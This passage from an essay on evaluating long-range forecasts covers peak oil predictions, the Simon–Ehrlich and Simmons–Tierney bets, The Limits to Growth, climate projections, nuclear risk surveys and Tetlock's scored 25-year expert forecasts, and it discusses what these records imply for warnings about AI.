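Hubbert's date also benefited from errors that partly cancelled. He underestimated how much oil the country would produce, and he assumed a single symmetric curve, although the real one had more than one peak. If he had known that the country would produce at least 258 billion barrels, he would have put the peak at half that, 129 billion, which is 76.5 billion more than it had produced by 1956. At about 3 billion barrels a year, his curve would have peaked in about 1981, so a better estimate of the total would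 have made his date worse.

### What a judge could have checked

Hubbert's curves predicted how much oil would be produced each year, as well as the date of the peak. In IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, the energy researcher Vaclav Smil notes that production exceeded Hubbert's forecast by nearly 20% in 1970 and was 2.3 times the forecast in 2000. A judge in 1975 might reasonably have forgiven the first error, which was modest for a forecast made 14 years earlier. The second was much more serious, and anyone judging the method in 2005 could have seen it. American production was still falling then, but much more slowly than it should have been if as little oil remained as his curves implied.

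Hubbert's own examples should also have raised doubts about his forecast of a single peak for the country as a whole. He wrote that production of a finite resource may pass through "one or several maxima", and in Illinois production had already peaked twice. Geologists found the first group of fields there from about 1905 by studying surface rocks. When they had found most of what this method could reveal, production fell for decades. From 1937 they used seismographs to map deeper rock, and production rose to a second, much higher peak in 1940. Hubbert even expected a third cycle from layers that nobody had yet explored.

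Oil production in Illinois had recovered after a decline, but production in Ohio, Hubbert's other example, had declined slowly since its peak in about 1896. A judge could not have known which state the country would resemble, so the two histories were a reason to give a second national rise a substantial probability. Ohio later passed its old record, and its production reached about 51 million barrels in 2025, nearly twice the 2019 figure.

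Estimates of total oil kept rising. In his 1956 paper, Hubbert raised a recent estimate for the Middle East from 155 billion barrels to 375 billion, and called the new figure only a rough guide. Several years earlier, he had conceded that estimates of the world's oil had usually been too low, "and often grossly so", but argued that the latest ones were based on a much more thorough survey of the world's rocks. In 1969 he raised his estimate of the world total to between 1,350 and 2,100 billion barrels.

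If estimates keep rising, a forecaster should expect the next revision to be upward too and raise the current figure in advance. The economist Richard Gonzalez made roughly this argument in 1957. He predicted that better techniques and new discoveries would prove estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels for the United States too low, and he cited an Interior Department estimate of 300 billion. The country's total production will pass 300 billion barrels in about 2034 if it continues at the 2025 rate. Reaching 590 billion, one of the Geological Survey's estimates from the 1960s, would take 67 years at that rate, so Hubbert's failure does not show that his most optimistic opponents were right.

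### Later forecasts of a world peak

Interest in peak oil revived in 1998, when the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in *Scientific American* that world production would peak soon after 2000. L. F. Ivanhoe and Kenneth Deffeyes made similar forecasts. Smil reports that some of these forecasters first expected the peak in 2000 or 2003, and that Deffeyes later predicted it for Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005. By 2018 world crude production was nearly 14% higher than in 2005.

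Campbell and Laherrère thought they had overcome the weaknesses of earlier estimates by using a private database of oil fields and extrapolating from each region's discoveries. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* (2003) tested these claims years before the shale boom. Campbell's estimate of the world's recoverable oil had risen from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002, an average of 29 billion a year. In 30 of 57 countries, companies had already discovered more oil than Campbell had estimated in 1997 that those countries would ever produce.

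The group's shorter-range forecasts had also gone wrong. In 1991 Campbell expected British production to fall by 10% a year, but it held steady until 1999 and then fell by less than 2% a year. The assumption that production follows a bell curve was also doubtful, since it seemed to hold in only 8 of 51 countries outside OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting states. These checks covered many countries and took only a few years, so they were a much better test of the method than Hubbert's single correct date.

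Several of these forecasters also predicted what would happen after the peak. Campbell warned of "war, starvation, economic recession, possibly even the extinction of homo sapiens", and Ivanhoe wrote of "the inevitable doomsday". These predictions are separate from the failed dates, and they remain untested because the world peak never came. American production did fall by half between 1970 and 2008 without a collapse, but the country could import oil, which the world as a whole cannot do. Hubbert was less gloomy in 1956. He thought that other fossil fuels could supply liquid fuel after the peak, and he expected nuclear power to become a major source of energy.

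### The Simmons–Tierney bet

In 2005, when oil cost about $65 a barrel, the journalist John Tierney challenged Matthew Simmons to a bet. Simmons ran a Houston investment bank for the energy industry and had written a book predicting a Saudi oil shock. He bet $5,000 that the average price in 2010 would be at least $200, after adjusting for inflation. Tierney's *Economic Optimism?* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2010) reports that the price reached $145 in summer 2008, fell below $50 in the recession that followed, and averaged just under $80 in 2010, or $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons died in August 2010, and the colleagues handling his affairs agreed that he had lost.

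Tierney accepted the bet following the example of the economist Julian Simon, who had won an earlier bet on the price of metals. In effect, Tierney was relying on how often past predictions of scarcity had failed. He admitted that he had not bet on the basis of any special knowledge of Saudi oil, yet he did better than Simmons, who knew far more about the industry.

The result is only limited evidence about the dispute as a whole. The bet seems to have been at even odds, according to a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib, so Simmons should have accepted it only if he thought a price of $200 was more likely than not. If Simmons gave it a 60% chance and Tierney gave it 5%, the outcome favors Tierney by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. That is moderate evidence, and it mainly concerns how high prices would go.

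Official forecasters did about as badly on price, though they were forecasting further ahead. In 2000 the EIA predicted that oil would cost about $28 in 2010, after adjusting for inflation, and the actual average on the New York exchange was $79.61. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8, the same factor by which the price Simmons bet on was too high. Simmons would have looked far-sighted if the bet's threshold had been $50. One of his friends, the peak oil writer Steve Andrews, called the wager "a bet too far" but said that the era of cheap oil had ended. That was a fair description of 2010, but by 2025 the average price of American crude was again $65, even without adjusting for twenty years of inflation, according to EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026).

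### What the peak oil forecasters got right

Official agencies had also been too optimistic about supply. Resilience's *Previous long-term government, industry oil forecasts badly overestimated supply* (2012) compares forecasts from 2000 with world production of liquid fuels in 2010, which was 87.1 million barrels a day. The EIA had predicted 93.2 million and the IEA 95.8 million, 7% and 10% too high. The recession probably explains part of the gap, but weak demand alone would have made oil cheaper than expected, and the price was nearly three times what was expected. In the years before 2010, people who warned of tight supply were a better guide than the agencies.

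The same article argues that crude oil production stopped growing in 2005, and that the official totals hid this by including other liquids, such as those extracted from natural gas. The choice of definition can change when a forecast resolves, but the United States passed its 1970 record under both definitions. With natural gas liquids included, it did so in 2014, according to the Department of Energy's *Annual Petroleum Production in the United States More Than Doubled* (2019), four years earlier than for crude oil alone.

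A narrower defence is that Hubbert meant only conventional oil, which flows easily from the rock. His 1956 estimate partly supports this, because it covered only oil that companies could extract by methods already in use. He also judged, correctly, that better extraction methods would not delay the peak much over the next 10 or 15 years. However, a forecast limited to the methods of 1956 cannot show how much oil a country will eventually produce, which is what energy policy depended on. Defenders who exclude shale now that it has reversed the decline are also changing the criteria after the result is known.

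Ugo Bardi, a chemist and peak oil author, accepts in *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018) that the forecasters misjudged unconventional oil and gave the wrong date for the world peak, but he calls their work a valuable warning of difficulties to come. Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010) similarly argues that even a small chance of an imminent peak could justify conserving energy and investing in alternatives, because being unprepared would do so much harm.

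This is a good argument for precaution, but it depends on how likely the peak was, and the best-known forecasts did not give a probability. Hubbert drew two curves without saying how much more likely he thought the first was, and Deffeyes named a specific day. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance of a world peak before 2010 could have recommended much the same precautions, and would have had a Brier score of only 0.04 when the peak did not come.

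## Past warnings about famine, minerals, climate and nuclear attack

John Tierney's bet on the price of oil followed one that the economist Julian Simon won in 1990 against Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford. Ehrlich became famous in 1968 with *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass famine, and also wrote that a gambler could take even money on England not existing in the year 2000. Simon proposed a bet that was easier to settle. He let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and bet that their prices would fall after adjusting for inflation.

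### Ehrlich's metals and Ehrlich's famines

According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each $200 would buy in 1980. If those quantities cost more in real terms in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid $576.07. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, a newsletter that sides with Simon, puts the average fall at 36%, in a decade when the world's population grew by 850 million. The debt was in 1990 dollars, and the original $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,600 by then. Ehrlich was unmoved, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports on the way down that all is well so far.

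Simon was at least partly lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet with the same metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods, and 1998 to 2008 was his best.

Those 99 periods contain much less information than 99 separate ones would, because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years. The data also end near the top of a commodity boom. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier rerun that used only the ten separate decades of the twentieth century. Simon would have won five of those bets by large margins, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century. According to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*, Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data extended the series to 2022 and found that the metals' prices were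 not much different from those of 1900.

If prices have swung widely around a nearly flat trend, one decade of prices is weak evidence about scarcity. Suppose Ehrlich had a 60% chance of winning in any given decade if his view was right, and a 40% chance if Simon's was. Simon's victory then favors Simon's view by a factor of only 1.5. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, as if Simon had borrowed Ehrlich's metals, sold them and promised to buy them back in 1990. Ehrlich could lose no more than the metals were worth, but Simon's possible loss had no limit. Emmett and Grabowski think Simon should have insisted on a much larger basket, since a handful of metals can easily rise in price by chance while resources in general become cheaper.

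Ehrlich's famine forecasts are much stronger evidence against him than the bet, though people mention them less often. He wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions that decade, but not hundreds of millions. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests, and India, which Ehrlich had nearly given up on, was roughly self-sufficient in grain by the end of the decade. If we read his wording as 95% confidence, the outcome favors someone who gave famine on that scale a 20% chance over Ehrlich by a factor of 16 (0.80/0.05).

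### The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows was herself the lead author of a famous warning, *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It presented twelve runs of World3, a computer model that she and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the long-term future. In World3, population and industry both feed their own growth, because more people have more children and more factories allow more investment in factories. Farmland, minerals and the environment's capacity to absorb pollution limit this growth.

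In the "standard run", which assumes no change in policy, minerals become harder to extract, and industry must put more of its capital into mining. That leaves less for farms, schools, hospitals and replacing worn-out machines. Industrial output falls first, then food production, and finally population. Doubling the initial resources only changes the cause of the collapse from depletion to pollution. Holding the population constant from 1975 does not prevent collapse either, because industrial capital keeps growing until the resources run out.

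In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) points out that every turning point in the graphs of *The Limits to Growth* comes after 2000, and traces critics' frequent claim that the book predicted resource exhaustion by 1990 to a 1972 review. In the book's standard run, according to Graham Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), industrial output per person starts to decline sharply in about 2015, death rates rise from 2020, and population falls after about 2030.

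Several researchers have compared the scenarios with data. Turner (2008) found that data from 1970 to 2000 resembled the standard run and did not match scenarios with much better technology or a deliberate end to growth. In a 2014 update, Turner again found more support for the standard run. Herrington used a later version of the model to compare four scenarios with data on ten variables, and counted how often each scenario fit most closely, allowing ties. The last three columns of the table give the gap between scenario and data in the most recent year available.

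| Scenario | What ends growth | Times closest | Population | Food per person | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Depletion, then collapse | 4 | −6% | −15% | −4% |
| Doubled resources | Pollution, then collapse | 6 | −5% | −14% | −2% |
| Comprehensive technology | Rising cost of technology, then moderate decline | 7 | −5% | −12% | −1% |
| Stabilised world | Deliberate limits, without collapse | 3 | −11% | −10% | −1% |

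Herrington's comparison is weak evidence that collapse is coming, because most of the gaps between the scenarios are tiny. Herrington explains that the doubled-resources and technology scenarios hardly diverge before 2020. Suppose that errors in the model and data are typically about 10% and follow a bell curve. On human welfare, the technology scenario misses by 1% and the standard run by 4%, which favors the technology scenario by a factor of 1.08. If two scenarios differed by 30% and the data matched one of them exactly, the factor would be about 90. Decades of agreement before the turning point are therefore weaker evidence than a few years of agreement after it. The comparison also has no scenario in which growth continues, so it cannot show that growth is more likely to end than to continue.

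In the standard run, industrial output per person had almost stopped growing by the last five years of Herrington's data, while actual output was still rising. Such a difference can distinguish between rival forecasts, and it counts against the standard run, or at least against its dates.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted the model's parameters to fit about fifty years of data. This cut the overall error by 18%, and the refitted model collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run out. Some of the new values are strange. The average life of industrial capital rises from 2 years to 15, and the labour force participation fraction becomes 1.02, which would mean more workers than people available to work. Nebel and colleagues warn that the fit holds only for the rising part of the curves and that nobody should rely on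 the timing of the peak. They cite recent falls in measures of education and welfare, but those came during the Covid-19 pandemic, a kind of shock World3 cannot reproduce. In their data, industrial output was growing more slowly but had not begun to fall.

### Climate projections

Forecasts of global warming have done much better. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of average global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures observed from each projection's publication until 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

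A climate projection combines a claim about physics with an assumption about future emissions, which depend on economics and politics. To test the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues divided the temperature change by the change in "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

warming per doubling = 3.7 × temperature change ÷ change in forcing

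Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from an extra 2 watts per square metre, but the world warmed by 0.6°C from an extra 1.3 watts. The temperature forecast was 50% too high, but the physics was nearly right, because the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.67°C in the model and 1.71°C in reality. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The correction used measured forcings and the same formula for every model, which reduces the risk of making excuses for failed forecasts after the event. Five projections that had failed on temperature now passed, but one from 1970 that had passed now failed. Several other early models had also been right about temperature partly through luck. They were too sensitive to carbon dioxide but left out other influences, and the two errors roughly cancelled, much as Hubbert's did for peak oil. RealClimate (2019),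 a blog by climate scientists, concludes from the study that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons".

These projections were easier to test than those in *The Limits to Growth* because they differed from the obvious alternative, no warming, from the first decade onward. They forecast temperature, so their success does not show that predictions of famine or social collapse caused by warming are equally reliable.

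### Nuclear attack

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports their estimates of the chance that different kinds of attack would happen somewhere in the world within ten years.

| Attack | Average | Median |
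|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 39.8% | 40% |

None of these attacks had happened by the time Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reanalyzed the answers nearly twenty years later in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. That no nuclear attack occurred in the ten years refutes the four respondents who had said 100%, but it is only weak evidence about the average answer of 29.2%. A decade without an attack is only 1.4 times as likely under a forecast of 2% as under one of 29.2% (0.98/0.708). Booker and colleagues ran an illustrative Bayesian update that started from the experts' answers, and it lowered the average only to 23.2%.

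The four kinds of attack together provide a somewhat stronger test. Lugar suggested that the combined risk might be as high as 70% over ten years, though Booker and colleagues could not work out how he had calculated it. Ten years without any such attack would be three times as likely if the combined risk were 10% as if it were 70%.

Much higher forecasts are easier to reject. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressional hearing that there was a 20% chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year, though he added that it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, objected that 20% a year comes to nearly 90% over a decade, and preferred a figure about ten times lower. Garwin spoke only about the coming year, but if the risk had stayed at 20% a year, the probability of 19 years without a nuclear attack would have been 1.4%. At a constant 2% a year, it would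 have been 68%, about 47 times as high.

The Lugar survey's forecasts of new nuclear-armed states provide a better test than its forecasts of attacks. The median respondent expected two new nuclear-armed states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea has joined, with its first test in 2006. Only 8 of 77 respondents had expected fewer than two within ten years. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events, a forecast of one new state in twenty years implies a 37% probability of the actual result, about 25 times the 1.5% implied by a forecast of six. The true ratio is probably smaller, because one country's bomb can prompt its neighbours to build their own, but the result is still far more informative than one decade without an attack.

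Lugar chose the experts himself, wanted to draw attention to proliferation, and warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that 16.5% of the ten-year nuclear forecasts fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 1.3% in each adjacent band. Many of the experts in that range probably said 50% because they did not know, and such answers help to pull the average above the median.

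### Have doomsayers always been wrong?

The famines Ehrlich predicted never came, and neither did the predicted peak in world oil production. Many people therefore discount new warnings, including those about AI, arguing that doomsayers have always been wrong. They are treating past warnings as a reference class and using the share that came true as the probability that a new one will.

A simple version uses Laplace's rule of succession, which turns k successes in n past cases into a probability for the next case:

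probability = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If none of 20 past warnings came true, the rule gives the next one a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%, of coming true. If none of 100 did, it gives about 1%. So even if every past warning was a false alarm, the argument supports a low probability, not zero, and many people would want precautions against a 1% chance of human extinction.

The premise is also false for many natural choices of reference class. Epidemiologists warned of a new respiratory pandemic for decades before Covid-19, and most of the old climate projections were right. Someone who grouped AI warnings with those projections would get (10 + 1)/(17 + 2), or 58%, which is as hard to take seriously as zero. A sceptic can reply that some classes are still better than others, and that we should choose past cases that share whatever made the old warnings fail. Resource forecasters mostly failed because they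 underestimated new technology and how high prices encourage people to find substitutes. People who expect a catastrophe from AI assume rapid technical progress, so this explanation does not apply to them. Other causes of false alarms do apply, such as frightening forecasts attracting attention and people easily imagining a vivid route to disaster while forgetting how many steps it needs.

Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the layer is slowly recovering. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed.

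However, a forecaster who says that prevention averted a disaster needs evidence that people acted and that their action made the difference. The evidence is strong for ozone, because scientists could measure both the gases and the damage. The software case is less clear, since some countries that did much less to prepare also had few problems. Ehrlich cannot use this defence, because he said the famines would come whatever anyone did.

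Judging a forecast also requires knowing whether it allows for prevention. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and there is an 80% chance that they will act. The overall probability is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. A campaigner who says "50%" and a forecaster who says "14%" may therefore agree. Lugar asked for the overall chance of an attack, so his respondents should have allowed for efforts to secure nuclear material.

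How to count prevented disasters depends on the question. Suppose that 5 of the 20 failed warnings led to effective prevention. The estimated chance that the next disaster will happen stays at 4.5%, because none of the 20 disasters happened. But those five warnings deserved action, so the estimated chance that the next warning does too rises to 6/22, or 27%. People who cite the record as a reason to ignore a warning are usually using the chance that the disaster will happen to judge whether the warning deserves action.

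The remaining objection is that people can only see predictions of extinction fail, however high the risk, but this applies only to disasters that leave no observers. People would have noticed the famines, an oil shortage or a nuclear explosion in a city, so the failure of those forecasts is ordinary evidence.

Some philosophers think survivors may be able to learn something from their survival. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed being shot, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. For recent risks, the dispute makes only a modest difference. If survival counts as evidence, the 81 years since 1945 favor an annual extinction risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by a factor of about two. If it does not, they favor neither. Humanity's much longer survival before 1945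 is evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids, but it is almost no evidence about a technology that did not yet exist.

Even with these objections, a long history of false alarms can justify discounting most of a new warning, but it does not justify thinking the disaster less likely than if nobody had warned of it. Suppose a reader would put the chance of some disaster at 1% without a warning, and that experts warn of 90% of real disasters. If they also give warnings in 9% of cases where nothing is coming, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 9%. If they do so in 45% of such cases, it should raise the estimate only to about 2%, which is still above the original 1%.

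The dates in these warnings deserve less trust than the rest of their content. Ehrlich and the forecasters of a world oil peak named dates that passed without the events they predicted, and the standard run in The Limits to Growth seems to have turned down too soon. This lesson applies poorly to AI. Resource forecasters were early largely because they underestimated technology, and someone who underestimates progress in AI will expect dangerous systems too late.

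## Expert forecasts of ten years or more that have been scored

Famous warnings are a poor sample of long-range forecasts, because people remember the dramatic ones and few included probabilities. A better test is to ask many people the same precise questions, record their probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began such tests in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project on forecasts of one to five years. The last 25-year forecasts reached their end date in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored the answers.

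### Nuclear weapons and borders

Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 proliferation experts and 9 experts on border disputes and secession. To count as an expert in 1997, a participant had to have written articles or other analysis on the subject. The others were highly educated generalists.

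For each country on a list, the forecasters gave the probability that it would officially declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change, either because a region broke away and at least one other state recognised it, or because the border between two states moved through force or negotiation.

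Tetlock wanted questions that were hard but not hopeless, so he chose things that change slowly and left out cases such as Iceland getting nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 proliferation questions resolved "yes", a base rate of 12%. Pakistan and North Korea count twice each because they were on both lists, and India counts once because it was only on the 1988 list. Nine of the 40 border questions, or 23%, resolved "yes".

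The forecasters could only give probabilities in steps of 10%, from 0% to 100%. Tetlock told them to answer zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. They spent only about a minute on each country.

The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" rows show the score someone would have got by always forecasting the true frequency for that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

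| Subject | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over all three periods, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. The experts raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance that a country would go nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. They also missed fewer of the countries that did go nuclear. Tetlock and colleagues had instead expected experts to exaggerate the danger they study, since experts' careers benefit when it looks important.

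Border experts had no such advantage. They averaged 0.097, and the non-experts did slightly better at 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. As the forecast period lengthened, error grew about 2.5 times faster for borders than for proliferation. The border forecasters beat the base rate by a third at 5 years, but by only about an eighth at 25 years.

Averaging several people's probabilities improved on the typical individual in both subjects, and helped most at 25 years.

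### How much the proliferation result proves

The experts' lead looks very secure in the statistical tests, but those tests count each country in each period as a separate observation, for a total of 126. Only ten of these are cases of a country going nuclear, and all ten come from the decisions of three governments. Even those decisions were not all independent, since Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's within weeks.

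Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to three commentaries, list the average 25-year forecasts by country. ("Meliorism" is their name for the view that long-range forecasting can work on some subjects.) These are some of them:

| Country | Experts | Non-experts | Declared nuclear power by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
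| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

If we treat each group's averages as one person's forecasts, and the countries as independent, the outcomes for all 23 places on the two lists favor the experts by a factor of about 6.6. That would raise an undecided reader's confidence in the experts from 50% to 87%, which is a useful but modest gain after a quarter of a century.

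The experts were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons than how many would. Their average forecasts add up to about 3.8 new nuclear powers and the non-experts' to about 4.0, but the actual number was three. The two groups were also almost equally well calibrated. A forecast of a 10% chance of human extinction involves no list of countries to rank, so how far to trust it depends on whether the forecasters set probabilities at the right level. The proliferation experts showed little advantage over the non-experts in doing that.

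Iran is the clearest case of a country that came close to building a nuclear bomb. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if it had built one, the experts' lead grew slightly, because they had given Iran a higher probability than the comparison group had. The lead shrank but did not disappear when the researchers also assumed that Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Libya had followed. On the country averages, the factor of 6.6 would have risen to about 8.3 if Iran had built a bomb, and fallen to about 2 if Iraq and Saudi Arabia had built them too.

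Tetlock and colleagues argue that the experts did not do well only because many of the questions were easy, as the one about Sweden was in 1997. They report that the experts still did better on the hard cases, even when those are limited to the three countries that went nuclear. That narrowest test is weak, since scoring people only on events that happened favours whoever gives higher probabilities. The experts also led when Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya counted as hard cases, which is more convincing.

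Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose questions forecasters had some chance of answering well, in a fairly calm period of history. They also fitted a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. On that projection, proliferation experts would still do better after 100 years than someone who says 50% to everything, while border forecasters would lose that advantage soon after 50 years. Saying 50% every time is an easy standard to beat when events are rare. At 25 years it scores 0.25, where lower is better, while saying zero every time scores 0.12 on proliferation and 0.23 on borders.

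### Why expertise helped on one subject only

The three commentators offered different explanations. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist, proposed that expertise helps most when the link between causes and events is moderately regular. If the link is very regular, non-experts can see it too, and if it is very irregular, nobody can. A country needs a fairly definite set of things to get a nuclear weapon, but borders change for many local reasons.

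Tetlock and colleagues think four questions may capture most of what the proliferation experts knew. They ask whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, whether treaties or alliances could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or economic help could make it stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan declared in 1998, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

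Poast argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that people who follow Iran's nuclear programme in the news will probably misjudge its progress, because they underestimate the technical difficulty of building a weapon. He thinks a border dispute is easier for an outsider to understand. The border experts may also have done poorly because they had to answer questions about places as different as Canada, Sudan and Kazakhstan, and hardly anyone knows the politics of all of them.

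Etel Solingen, the third commentator, suggested that non-experts reasoned like "neorealists", who hold that states in a dangerous world will arm themselves if they can. If so, the non-experts should have overestimated the chance that countries with the means and a hostile neighbour would go nuclear. Tetlock and colleagues checked eight such countries that did not go nuclear, and the non-experts had given higher probabilities than the experts for six of them. But they had also given lower probabilities than the experts for India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had hostile neighbours too. The non-experts' forecasts were mostly closer to the middle, as one would expect from people who knew less.

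None of these explanations settles whether AI specialists should forecast an AI catastrophe better than outsiders. Like the proliferation experts, they know technical facts that outsiders don't. But the proliferation experts could study several countries that had already built bombs, while there has been no AI catastrophe to study.

Poast also doubts that yes-or-no questions are the right ones to score, because a good theory makes conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the powers of Western and Central Europe stayed at peace with one another. Poast therefore considers the forecast "quite accurate", but it would be fairer to call it untested, since a conditional forecast can be tested only when its condition comes true. Tetlock and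 colleagues agree that a government would rather know how sanctions or threats would change the odds of an Iranian bomb than know the odds alone, but they point out that the possible conditions are endless.

### The nuclear-war forecasts

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, with horizons of up to a century.

| Deadline | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
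|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

The experts gave nuclear war a lower probability over the first 25 years, although only the gap for 2007 is statistically significant. They scored better because no nuclear war occurred. This is very weak evidence that they are better forecasters, since a forecast of 11% gives 25 years without nuclear war a probability only 1.09 times as high as a forecast of 18% does (0.89/0.82).

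At 50 and 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answers, so knowing which group has scored better so far does not help a reader choose a number for 2047 or 2097. The chance of war between 2022 and 2047, given none before, is the 2047 figure minus the 2022 figure, divided by the chance of reaching 2022 without a war. This is (0.29 − 0.11)/0.89, or 20%, for the experts and (0.30 − 0.18)/0.82, or 15%, for the non-experts. The experts' forecasts therefore implied a lower chance of war than the non-experts' for the first 25 years but a higher one for the next 25, though opinions varied so much within each group that this difference may mean nothing.

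Tetlock and colleagues then asked what would have happened to the scores if a nuclear war had broken out. The ranking reverses.

| History | Experts' Brier | Non-experts' Brier | Experts' log score | Non-experts' log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

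This reversal is partly arithmetic, since whoever gives an event the lower probability scores worse if it happens. But its size depends on the scoring rule. An early war would have put the experts behind by 2.4 times the lead that peace gave them under the Brier score, and by almost five times under the log score.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for extreme risks. They argue that the Brier score suits routine outcomes, which cluster around an average, while disasters such as wars may follow a distribution in which a few events cause most of the damage. Society has much more to lose from an expert who dismisses a real threat than from one who is slightly too pessimistic about a false one, and they want forecasters to share society's aversion to the first mistake.

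Their case is persuasive, with two qualifications. First, both rules are proper, so switching from one to the other should not make an honest forecaster report a higher number. It changes the reward for working out whether a small risk is 1% or 0.01%. Second, the 1997 forecasts cannot show the benefit of that change, because the scale was too coarse to record such differences. People who believed 4% and people who believed one in a million both had to answer zero, and Tetlock and colleagues then changed every zero to 1% so that a surprise would not produce an infinite penalty. They now favor asking first whether the event will ever happen and then asking for dates, which lets people express very small probabilities.

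The forecasters' general views explain much more of their nuclear-war estimates than their proliferation forecasts do. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of war at every horizon, with a correlation of 0.55 at 10 years and 0.77 at 100 years. These views were uncorrelated with their proliferation forecasts, and people who expected more proliferation were not noticeably more likely to expect war. A good record on proliferation therefore doesn't help much in judging whether someone is right about deterrence, and their nuclear-war forecasts seem to have depended on their views about deterrence.

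### Why most old forecasts cannot be graded

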